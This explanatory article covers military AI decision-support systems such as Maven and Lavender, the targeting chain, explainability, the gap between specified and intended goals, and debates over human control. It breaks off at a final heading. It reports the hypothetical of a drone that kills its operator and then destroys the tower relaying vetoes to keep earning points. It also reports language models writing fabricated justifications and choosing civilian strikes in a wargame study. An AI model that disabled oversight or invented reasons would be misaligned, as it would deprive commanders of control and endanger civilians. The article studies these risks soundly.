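# Explainability methods for human oversight of military AI decision-support systems

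## Military decision-support systems and the people who approve their output

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives predictions, recommendations or plans to a person who formally makes the decision. Armed forces use such systems to find targets in imagery, combine reports from many sensors, rank possible strikes and draft operational plans. Logistics and medical staff use them too, but most public debate concerns targeting, where an officer who accepts a bad recommendation may kill the wrong people.

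*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces military decision-support software back to the 1970s, when it ran on decision trees that engineers wrote by hand. Rule-based tools are still common. For example, a program calculates how far an aircraft can fly by putting fuel and speed into a formula, and the same inputs always give the same answer. Newer systems instead learn statistical patterns from large datasets. A learned system that identifies missiles compares new sensor data with the objects that people labelled "missile" in its training data and reports how well they match, without using a written definition of a missile. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, commissioned a study of this change, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. According to the study, learned systems can take on problems that nobody knows how to reduce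 to rules, but users find their output harder to predict and explain, and they can fail in ways that no test anticipated.

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, distinguish between descriptive, predictive and prescriptive functions, and note that one system may perform all three. A descriptive output might label a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. A prescriptive one, in the ICRC's example, gives 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends a strike with long-range artillery. An officer who receives this recommendation mainly has to decide whether to trust it, rather than do most of the thinking themselves, as they would with only a label.

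### Systems in use

The best documented system is the US military's Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir now builds. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using computer vision to sort through drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the think tank CSIS, describes a single map-based screen on which users can see detections, choose a target, compare ways of striking it and order the strike. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

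Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official's conference remarks reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 in 38 days. These figures don't show how many of the targets were the right ones. The White House called all of them legitimate military targets, but *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites press reports of destroyed civilian facilities.

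Israel has used Gospel and Lavender in Gaza to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Gospel deals mainly with buildings and Lavender with people. Ukraine's Delta pools battlefield sensor data, lets users query it and uses algorithms to derive recommendations from it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) discusses all three systems and says that most military decision-support systems are still in research and development.

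### One target, from detection to damage assessment

Suppose a commander wants to stop missile fire from a certain district, where a long truck is parked beside a warehouse. Armed forces differ in how they would handle this. The outline below follows the American process as Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it. That article is a journalist's account and is simpler than the doctrine.

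**Detection.** A satellite or drone photographs a truck. A vision model draws a box around it on the analyst's screen and labels it a possible launcher, and the analyst confirms or rejects the label. Software screens the images first because there are too many for people to review. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Analysts therefore mostly check what the model has flagged, and they may never see a launcher that it misses.

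**Fusion.** Other software links the detection to radar returns, intercepted communications and entries in intelligence databases. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, has said that before such tools his colleagues spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Old database entries enter the combined picture along with new ones, which seems to have happened with the school in Minab that a US missile struck on the first day of the war.

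**Nomination.** Intelligence staff keep a database that may hold thousands of possible targets. They also keep "no strike" lists of places such as schools. If they think the truck is a launcher, they nominate it as a target. Software can sort the candidates by type and rank them by importance, which affects what the commander sees first.

A weaponeer, a specialist who matches munitions to targets, chooses one for the truck. At this step, Maven proposes and ranks aircraft or other units that could carry out the strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Al-Monitor (2026) describes a Pentagon demonstration in which Maven turned an observed threat into a targeting workflow with options for a commander.

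**Legal and collateral-damage review.** Software can model a weapon's effects and estimate how many civilians it might harm. A lawyer then advises the commander on the consequences of the strike. Under the ICRC's reading of the law, people must still judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

The commander approves or rejects the strike. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," according to DefenseScoop. In the same statement, he praised AI for cutting hours or days of work to seconds.

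**Strike and assessment.** Operations staff issue the tasking order and a unit fires. Analysts then study new imagery to see what the weapon did. Klare writes that Maven can also review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. A mistaken assessment of one strike can therefore directly affect the choice of the next.

People make decisions at several points in the targeting process before the commander does. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of targeting work. By the time a proposed target reaches the commander, it has a label, a supporting file, a priority ranking and a proposed weapon, and a model may have contributed to each. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven and roughly 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.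 This is an impressive saving in staff, but it leaves far fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

### Four kinds of model

**Image classifiers and detectors** take pixels as input. A classifier gives the whole image one label, while a detector draws a box around each object it finds and attaches a label and a score. The score shows how strongly the model associates the object with that label, but a score of 0.92 does not by itself mean a 92 percent chance of being right. Testers have to measure how scores relate to error rates on images like those the model will process in use.

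**Data-fusion and ranking systems** combine the output of detectors with signals, text, locations and records to produce a single picture, an alert or a ranked list. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radar, acoustic sensors and social media posts and, the company claims, alerts users when conditions they have set are met. Ranking systems may also rank people. The US National Security Agency's Skynet program reportedly analysed phone metadata from Pakistan and scored individuals by how closely their movements and contacts resembled those of terrorist couriers.

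**Planners trained by reinforcement learning** take the state of a situation, usually a simulated one, and output an action, such as moving a company to a ridge. The state includes the units' positions, their fuel and ammunition, and the terrain. During training, the program runs the simulation repeatedly and receives a numerical reward, which might add points for ground taken and subtract points for vehicles lost. Training gradually adjusts the program's policy, the rule that assigns an action to every state, towards the highest expected total reward. Because nobody has to teach it tactics, the program can find moves that no human planner had considered, but there may also be no human reasoning behind a move for an officer to ask about. Such planners are naturally suited to simulation and wargaming, a strategic-level use of AI about which Nadibaidze and colleagues found few public details.

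**Agents built on language models** take in written requests, documents and the output of other software, and produce text such as summaries, briefings and draft plans. They can also operate other programs. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Thunderforge, a Pentagon project, would bring such agents to planners at the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. COA-GPT, an experimental planning tool, generates and compares courses of action, and officers can direct it by drawing on a shared map. It is meant to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies in May 2026 to put their AI models on classified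 networks.

One product often contains several of these, and outsiders can struggle to tell which part did what. During the Iran campaign, Maven's language model was Anthropic's Claude. Defense One calls it an add-on that helps the other modules work together and does not itself recommend targets. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate target lists and rank them. The two accounts may be compatible, since an officer could type a request to the language model and get back a ranking that an older algorithm computed. In that case, the officer would learn little from an explanation of the language model about why the truck came third on the list.

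### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Weapon systems are usually classified by the person's position relative to the "loop" of selecting and engaging targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains the terms as US policy uses them. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon needs no further intervention. US policy does not prohibit human-out-of-the-loop weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government has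 said that what counts as appropriate varies with the weapon and the situation.

States have argued over the definition of autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The chair of a group of government experts that meets in Geneva told a United Nations committee that the group had adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quote the agreed wording, which covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening, and cause loss of life by doing so. They find it too broad. They also note that some landmines and missile interceptors have counted as autonomous weapons for decades under the similar American definition. A weapon can therefore be autonomous without AI, and a decision-support system that relies heavily on AI may have no connection to a weapon.

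The distinction between a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon is clear on paper, but time pressure blurs it. An air-defence battery might fire at an incoming object in ten seconds unless its operator presses "stop", while a decision-support system might show an officer a target and give ten seconds to press "approve". The battery is an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop, and the decision-support system has a human in the loop. Yet both people see a symbol and a score, and neither can check anything in ten seconds. The remaining difference is that if neither person acts, the battery fires but the officer's strike does not go ahead. Requiring approval is therefore a real safeguard, though a weak one if the officer approves nearly everything. Human Rights Watch (2013) applied similar reasoning to weapons, and counted them as fully autonomous where supervision was so limited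 that the human on the loop was effectively out of it.

It is uncertain how close real practice comes to this. A rate of a thousand strikes in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given approval, because many officers work in parallel and staff may have studied some of the targets for months. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Lavender's output was approved within seconds were probably wrong. The ICRC's concern applies however long approval takes. When software merges several steps of analysis that each used to involve a person into one output, the user's task can shrink to a single choice of whether to rely on the system.

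### The vocabulary of explanation

An officer who wants to do more than that needs some account of where the recommendation came from. Whether one is available depends first on the model. A model is *opaque* when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Large neural networks are opaque because their output depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training, and no single number stands for anything an officer would recognise.

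An *interpretable* model is simple enough for a person to follow directly. For example, a model might give the truck one point for being longer than twelve metres, two for standing within a kilometre of a known launch site, and three for a matching radio signal, and nominate anything with at least four points. The truck is long and the signal matches, so it scores four. An analyst can redo that sum and object that fuel tankers are long too. The model may still be wrong, but the analyst can see how it reached its score. With a neural network, the analyst needs an *after-the-fact explanation*, which a separate method produces once the network has given its answer. One such method covers parts of the photograph in turn and records how far the score falls each time. This gives an estimate of what the network did, which can have its own errors.

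Explanations also differ in how much they cover. Some explain *one output* and show the officer why this truck received this score. Others explain how a *whole model* behaves in general, for example that it relies mostly on a vehicle's shape across thousands of test images. Engineers who test a detector before it enters service need the general explanation. It could mislead the officer, because this truck may be an exception where the score depended mostly on the warehouse in the background.

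Finally, an explanation can be *faithful*, meaning that it reports what produced the output, or merely *plausible*, meaning that it sounds right. Suppose most of the launchers in the training photographs stood on concrete, and the network learned to respond to concrete. A faithful explanation of the truck's score would name the ground under it, which would rightly alarm the officer. An explanation that cited a long chassis and tubes on the back would sound far more sensible but be false. A tester could expose it by editing the picture to put the truck on grass and checking whether the score collapsed, but an officer with a minute to decide could not. Language models add to the difficulty because they write fluent reasons on request. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns commanders that such models may fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a wrong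 recommendation.

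## The gap between the goal a system is given and the goal its users intend

An officer most needs a faithful explanation when the system works as built but recommends something the officer would refuse. This can happen because software optimises what people wrote down or labelled, which is rarely everything they wanted. This difference is called the specification gap.

### The definition

Suppose a system has a list of options and gives each a score, S, which is its specified objective. S might be the probability of destroying a target. The system recommends the option with the highest S. Its users would rank the same options by their own lights. Call the value they place on each option V, even if nobody has ever put numbers on it. The size of the gap is the intended value that users lose by taking the recommendation:

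gap = V(the option with the highest V) − V(the option with the highest S)

The gap is never negative. It is zero whenever the two rankings agree on the top option, even if they disagree on the rest, so a badly specified objective can go months without causing harm until an option appears that scores well on the specified objective S and badly on the intended objective V. A planner that compares ten thousand options is more likely to find such an option than one that compares ten. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) links this problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

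Nobody knows in advance how a strike will turn out, so S and V are both expected values. Both are calculated from the same information, so neither bad luck nor bad data counts towards the gap.

Military intentions usually include limits as well as preferences. A commander may want the best chance of destroying a target among the options that would kill no more than five civilians. The users' best option is then the one with the highest V within that limit. If the recommended option also respects the limit, the formula applies as before. If it doesn't, the system should report that the option breaks the limit and by how much, rather than a loss in V, because the users would not accept a breach of the limit for any gain in V. When every possible strike would break the limit, the commander would want to hold fire, but a system can recommend that only if someone has included "no strike" in its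 list of options.

### The munitions factory

*Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War Is an Illusion* (Maoz, 2026), an essay for MIT Technology Review, describes a hypothetical system that plans a strike on an enemy munitions factory. The system reports a 92% chance of success, and the operator approves the strike. The operator does not know that the figure depends partly on damage to a nearby hospital, which would draw firefighters away and leave the factory to burn. Maoz argues that such an operator is not really in control.

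The numbers in this example are illustrative. Option A hits the factory's munitions store, with a 60% chance of destroying the factory outright and a 40% chance of only starting a fire. Firefighters would normally save the factory from half of such fires, but with most crews at the hospital, they save it from only a fifth. The chance of destroying the factory is therefore 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.92. Option B uses a smaller weapon on the production hall and does not damage the hospital.

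| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of destroying the factory | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Same chance if firefighters respond normally | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Expected civilian deaths | 40 | 1 |
| Intended value, at a cost of 0.01 per expected death | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The system's only goal is to maximise the chance of destruction, so it recommends A. Without the damage to the hospital, A would have come second. If the users' intended value subtracts 0.01 for each expected civilian death, the gap is 0.84 − 0.52 = 0.32. If they instead set a ceiling of five deaths, A exceeds it by 35, so they would not consider it.

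When a developer turns a limit on deaths into a penalty, the software assigns a numerical value to each life, which few commanders would agree to. The penalty must also be large enough to change the ranking. At 0.001 per death, A still wins by 0.880 to 0.849, and B overtakes it only when the penalty reaches about 0.0018. A rule that excludes every option above the ceiling is safer, provided that the casualty estimate is right. But it doesn't account for the fact that harm to the hospital is part of how option A works, which an officer would care about. A version of A with four expected deaths would pass the ceiling and still succeed by sending the fire crews to a damaged hospital.

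The approver sees only "92%", which is accurate. About 92 out of a hundred such strikes would destroy the factory, so a tester who compared predicted with actual success would find nothing wrong. Showing the approver B's 85% as well would only make A look better.

The story leaves out the separate estimate of civilian harm and the "no strike" lists that real staffs use. A hospital beside a munitions store should be on such a list. Staff would miss it only if, for example, the estimate ignored secondary explosions or they had come to rely on the same software for both jobs.

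Maoz uses the term "intention gap", which *Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, a reply to the essay, describes as a gap between what AI systems calculate and what a human overseer can understand. The specification gap concerns goals instead, and it can exist even when the overseer understands the system perfectly. A ten-line spreadsheet that ranks strikes by their chance of success would also choose option A, and anyone could read it. The reply also objects that software has no intentions to discover. That objection doesn't apply to the definition above, which assumes only a program that sorts options by S.

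### Where the gap comes from

Training labels are one source of this gap. Developers train a learned system to reproduce its labels, so any flaw in what the labels stand for passes into the objective. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a presentation by an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, about a tool for "finding new terrorists". The organisation believes that the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. Its training data labelled some people as suspected militants and left everyone else unlabelled, meaning unknown rather than innocent. The algorithm looked for characteristics that the labelled people shared, then searched for them in the wider population. It was therefore given the goal of finding people who resembled those the army already suspected, while its users presumably intended to find lawful targets. In a book, the unit's commander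 suggests features such as sharing a chat group with a suspect or often changing phones and addresses, but civilians also change phones and addresses during a war.

Developers also leave out constraints, often because they seem too obvious to write down. In one of Colijn and Podar's invented scenarios, a drone attacks its target in a crowded marketplace because its programming takes no account of the people nearby. Scenarios like this show that this kind of failure is possible, but not how often it occurs. They also suggest that it is hard to prevent, because a developer who rules out strikes on hospitals may forget to rule out strikes on dams, and nobody can list everything that a decent officer would avoid.

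A numerical threshold turns a score into a yes or no, and it also sets how bad one kind of error is compared with another. Suppose p is the true probability that someone is a militant, and a commander regards killing the wrong person as k times as bad as letting a militant go. A strike is then worthwhile only if p is greater than k(1 − p), so p must exceed k/(k + 1). For a commander who thinks the first error is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. If staff lower it to 0.8 to fill a day's target list, they are treating that error as only four times as bad, perhaps without anyone noticing that they have made a moral decision.

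A system can apply a threshold to a proxy. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation described software that an Israeli unit had to use when estimating civilian casualties for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower to estimate how many people were in a district, and divided by the number thought to live there. A building with an occupancy rate of 25% or less got a green light, which meant that a commander could consider bombing it. A soldier in the unit objected that the method missed children without phones and people whose phones had dead batteries. A district average can also be wrong for individual buildings. If one of four equal-sized buildings is full and the other three are empty, the average is 25%, and a method that applies the average to each building would show green for the full one.

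Language models add another source of this gap because they have to interpret orders given in plain language. An officer might ask for "the quickest way to stop the missile fire from this district". "Quickest" could mean the shortest flight time, or the shortest time including legal review. "Stop" could mean destroying the launchers or cutting the road that supplies them. A model will usually answer even if the officer has not settled these points. If it then turns the request into a query or a set of weights for other software, that becomes the specified objective, and the officer may never see it.

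Officers have long had the same difficulty conveying their goals to one another. American doctrine asks a commander to state an operation's purpose and the desired end state, so that subordinates can adapt when the plan fails. This statement, called the commander's intent, is short because it relies on what both sides already know. A captain ordered to destroy a factory so that the enemy runs out of shells doesn't need a separate order to spare the hospital. The captain has learned the law of war, can ask questions, and may have to explain the plan back to the commander before carrying it out. People still misunderstand orders, as at Balaclava in 1854, when Lord Raglan ordered the cavalry to stop the enemy from removing some captured guns and the Light Brigade charged a different battery. But a system that ranks options by a single score has the captain's background knowledge, or the ability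 to refuse an unlawful order, only if someone has built it in.

### Failures that are not specification gaps

Several other failures can cause the same civilian deaths, but they need different remedies. If correct and current data would have changed the recommendation, the fault lay in the data. The reply to Maoz treats the Minab school strike as a failure of this kind. Human Rights Watch found another possible example in data the Israeli military had apparently published by mistake, where the population figures were consistent with a ten-year-old census. Updating such figures would not change the system's objective. In the factory case, by contrast, perfect data about the hospital would make the system more confident in option A.

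A system can also have the right objective and good data but be used in conditions unlike those it was trained in. Colijn and Podar give the example of changes in military uniforms, which make it harder for a model to recognise combatants. The launcher detector that learned to respond to concrete is another example. Its labels were correct, and its error would appear only when launchers stood on grass. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the system pursues a different objective in the new conditions. The boundary with the specification gap is blurred, but a practical test is whether more varied training examples, with the same labels and objective, would solve the problem.

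The remaining possibility is that the system did what its users wanted. If the people who set the objective would still choose a recommendation after seeing all of its consequences, there is no specification gap, even if a court or the victims might object. A specification gap is a departure from what users intended, and users can intend something cruel or unlawful.

*Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 with autonomous drones that had learned to target fuel canisters, some of which stood near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded near three civilians running for shelter, killing them. Moffett argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets is likely a war crime. If the Russians meant to hit only military fuel, there was also a specification gap, because canisters were a poor proxy for it. The rule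 may instead have been a permissive one, chosen without regard to whose fuel it was. The three civilians died because of a navigation error, however, so a better objective might not have saved them.

### Lavender

Lavender is the most often cited case, and accounts of it conflict. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) drew on six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and at its peak marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, the army approved sweeping use of the lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred and found it 90% accurate. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target to check that it was a man. The army denied using AI to identify militants in this way and said that an analyst had to examine every target independently.

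Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports that targets were approved within seconds. They write that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They cite the Washington Post's investigation, which only partly supports them. The Post reported that vetting a target took anywhere from three minutes to five hours, but also that the army cut the number of human-derived pieces of intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one, and that some soldiers attacked people without any corroboration. One source said that at certain times the only check was whether the target was male. Practice may well have differed between units and from week to week. The content of the check mattered more than its length, since confirming that someone is a man doesn't show whether he is a militant.

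The claim about commanders' rules is stronger for the number of civilians that officers could put at risk than for some other parts of the story. According to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024), the New York Times found that mid-ranking officers received authority to strike targets where up to 20 civilians might die. Human commanders chose that rule, so a flaw in Lavender's objective does not explain it. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed and said that its forces had followed the law, according to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*.

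The threshold is harder to classify. Human Rights Watch also reports that officers were responsible for setting it. But a senior officer told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", under constant pressure to find more. If commanders understood and accepted that this would mean more mistakes, they had made the rule more permissive, but if they still assumed 90% accuracy, the system was no longer doing what they thought they had approved. The sample could not have shown that the system was still 90% accurate, because accuracy at one threshold need not hold at a lower one. It also measured affiliation with Hamas, which is a proxy for being a lawful target, so a clerk in a Hamas-run ministry might count as a correct identification.

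The best evidence of a specification gap is in the training data. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. The system would therefore tend to pick out other people whose communications resembled theirs. When officers widened the definition, the senior officer said, Lavender began to select civil defence staff and police, "on whom it would be a shame to waste bombs". The remark shows that the users themselves did not want these targets. The same officer said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred because militants had given their phones to relatives or strangers, which is a data error rather than a specification gap.

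*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that there has been no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use. If the 10% error rate had held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them would have been wrongly marked. A good explanation of a man's rating might have revealed that it rested on a second-hand phone or on calls to an ambulance station. It would not have changed the civilian casualty allowance, which officers already knew.

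### The rogue drone and the dogfight

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a thought experiment to a London conference as if the Air Force had run it in simulation. In it, a drone earned points for destroying missile sites, and a human operator could veto each strike. The drone killed the operator because the vetoes kept it from earning points. When its trainers penalised it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the vetoes. After the story spread around the world, Hamilton said that he had misspoken.

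The story is therefore not evidence about any real system, though its logic is sound. Suppose that each of ten sites is worth 10 points and the operator vetoes three. The drone earns 70 points if it obeys and 100 if it kills the operator first. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator makes obedience the better choice, but the drone can still earn 100 by destroying the tower, which carries no penalty. Awarding 10 points for each obeyed veto would remove the incentive to attack either one, because obedience would also earn 100. The story also depends on a simulation in which the drone can hit the operator and the tower, and doing so stops the vetoes. A developer would have to build all of that and might notice the problem in the process.

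Establishing that a system's goal differs from its users' goal requires knowing what the users wanted as well as how the system behaved. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, held in August 2020 by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, an agent from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. Press reports said that it relied on head-on gun attacks, which pilots are not allowed to practise in training because the aircraft could collide. The contest allowed such attacks, although people sometimes cite this as an AI breaking the rules. If DARPA wanted to know who would win under the contest rules, there was no gap. The training ban protects pilots and aircraft in peacetime, and a pilot in a real war might take the shot. The gap would appear if someone put the same agent in a real jet to train alongside people, because the users would then care about collisions and the agent's objective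 might not give them enough weight.

### Attempts to measure the gap

Measuring the gap directly would require numbers for V, which armies do not have, but researchers have measured narrower things. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how often language models chose to attack civilian targets in a simulated air conflict. Each simulation had six fictional nations, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn, a nation could choose up to three of 30 actions. Fifteen of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets and five on "dual-use" targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each went through 30 simulations, ten in each of three regional settings.

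All three models attacked civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 did so in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini-2.5 0.90, though only the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically significant. Six nations can take up to 252 actions in a simulation, so even LLaMA-3.1's average could be little more than 1% of its actions. That is still alarming, because the possible targets include hospitals and refugee camps. Strikes on dual-use targets were far more common, at about 15 to 17 per simulation, with no significant difference between models.

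Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three historical attacks. A bridge counted as 5 and a hospital as 210. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test of a single decision would miss this increase, which matters for planning tools that refine their proposals over many rounds.

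All three models are old, so these results are better evidence about the method than about the models that armies might use now. Drinkall acknowledges that the design may also have encouraged violence, because half of the available actions were strikes. The study had no human players for comparison, so it can't show whether officers in the same game would have attacked fewer civilians. In terms of the definition, it counts breaches of a limit and estimates how serious they were, but it doesn't measure how much intended value the users lost, because it identifies no best option to compare with the model's choice.

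The reply to Maoz proposes extending this kind of testing to every part of a targeting system and publishing error rates for each. In the munitions factory case, this would help only if the tests measured civilian harm. If they measured only how well the system predicts whether a target will be destroyed, the system would score well for option A.

DARPA's In the Moment programme, which began in 2022, studies decisions on which competent people disagree, mainly in battlefield triage. Some experienced medics, alone with two casualties, would first treat the more badly wounded person, while others would first treat the one more likely to survive. There is no agreed right answer, so the researchers try to identify the attributes that lead a particular person to decide as they do, and measure how closely an algorithm's decisions match that person's. They also study whether people are more willing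 to delegate to an algorithm that decides as they would.

This comes closer to measuring V than a legal benchmark does, because it begins with what particular people would choose. But the score then depends on whom the researchers pick, and an algorithm could closely match a reckless medic. A system could also make the same choices as a person for different reasons. It might choose option B at the munitions factory because the smaller weapon was cheaper, in which case it would agree with a humane commander only until the prices changed.

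## Whether human control requires understanding how the system reached its advice

A system that agrees with a humane commander for the wrong reasons is dangerous mainly because nobody may notice. Maoz, a cognitive neuroscientist, thinks that at present nobody can. In his view, people who approve the output of systems they don't understand provide an illusion of oversight, and he calls for research into what happens inside those systems. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

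1. A person controls a use of force only if they can reject a bad recommendation for the right reason.
2. To do that, they must know what goal the system was pursuing and on what grounds it made the recommendation.
3. Current systems reveal neither.
4. So a person who merely approves recommendations does not control the use of force.
5. Methods of explaining AI systems could supply the missing knowledge.

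Step 4 follows from the first three, so anyone who denies it has to deny one of them. Step 5 is a separate claim, because officers may need an understanding that no method can give them.

### Rejecting for the right reason

Human control requires an officer to reject targets for the right reason. Suppose a system nominates 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. An officer who rejects 20 at random will, on average, stop two of the wrong strikes and 18 of the right ones. Although this officer often uses the veto, the officer's knowledge has no effect on who gets killed.

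Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that control is meaningful when humans make all the moral decisions and have enough time and information to make them. They warn that without those conditions, the person becomes a scapegoat for a badly designed system.

They also point out that control can come early. A crew that fires a guided torpedo at a ship has already made the moral decision, and the torpedo only carries it out. An unmanned vessel with orders to neutralise any contact that it classifies as a threat has more freedom to interpret its orders, and it is hard to say exactly where carrying out a decision becomes making one. People have more time to think when they exercise control early and better information when they exercise it late, so a good design uses both. In a targeting process,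 many people make moral decisions, at different times and with different information. The officer at the end therefore does not need to be able to catch every error, provided that someone else can catch it and has the power to act. Step 1 still holds, but it no longer shows that the *approver* has to understand the system.

### Rejecting advice without understanding it

In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw an early-warning system report an American missile launch, judged that the alarm was false and did not report it as an attack. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that Petrov is the sort of person people imagine when they call for a human in the loop. Petrov did not know what had gone wrong inside the system. He later said that a real first strike would have involved many more missiles than the few the system showed, and that he had been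 far from certain the alarm was false.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives a more ordinary example. A security system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a guard looks at the video and sees that there is no weapon. The guard doesn't know why the system made the mistake and doesn't need to know in order to recognize it.

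Step 2 is therefore false as it stands, because people can reject bad advice using their own evidence. But the guard was lucky that the error, a missing weapon, was visible on video. Video would not show whether a man who often changes phones is a militant. Even when the evidence exists, someone has to think to look for it. The officer who saw a 92% chance of destroying a munitions factory could have asked what the fire brigade would be doing, but nothing on the screen gave a reason to ask. An officer with two minutes can check perhaps one or two things, so a good explanation would help mainly by showing which ones to check.

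### Wood's case for predictability

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Nathan Wood (2024) disputes step 2 more directly. He argues that users of a weapon need to know when it will work and when it won't, and that knowing why adds little. Nobody can say in advance exactly what a drone or a soldier will do when mapping a network of tunnels, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. The user does need to predict how the drone will behave if it meets a locked door or a group of civilians, and people can learn that through training and long experience with the system.

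Wood's model is the military assault dog. Its handler cannot know its mind but learns when it will obey and when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist might explain better what drives dogs in general but would be worse at predicting this one. Wood's own dog, Buddy, has at least six kinds of sniffing. One of them means that Buddy knows there is food nearby and hopes to reach it before Wood does, so Buddy needs a leash. Wood could tell a stranger that this kind is faster and more frantic, but the stranger would not know what to compare it with.

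Wood also thinks explanations can do harm. An explanation short enough to read in combat will leave out many of the factors that influenced the output, while a full one would take too long to read and might require training in computer science. Commanders may decide that a system that provides explanations needs no specially trained handler, or treat the explanation as a formality before deployment. To show what does go wrong, Wood cites the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. He blames overconfidence, a poor interface and bad communication between units, none of which an explanation of the ship's combat system would have fixed. He does value explanations for engineers, who can use them to find faults before deployment and after accidents.

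The Vincennes case shows that understanding the equipment is not enough, but it doesn't show that understanding is unnecessary. Wood's comparison with dog handling is stronger, at least for weapons whose behaviour the handler can watch, but decision support differs in ways that weaken it. A handler sees when the dog bites the wrong person, whereas an officer who approves a strike on a suspected militant may never learn that the man was a clerk. Years of experience with the system could therefore make the officer more confident without making them any better at spotting its errors. A model can also change more abruptly than a dog. Wood and Rebera themselves note that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the old version, which would leave an officer's experience tied to a system no longer in use.

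Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems conservatively, accepting more missed targets to hit fewer civilians. This is reasonable for a paper about explanation, but it leaves out much of the problem. Lavender's users lowered its threshold on slow days, and what they had learned about its behaviour at the old threshold could have misled them.

### Benchmarks in place of reasons

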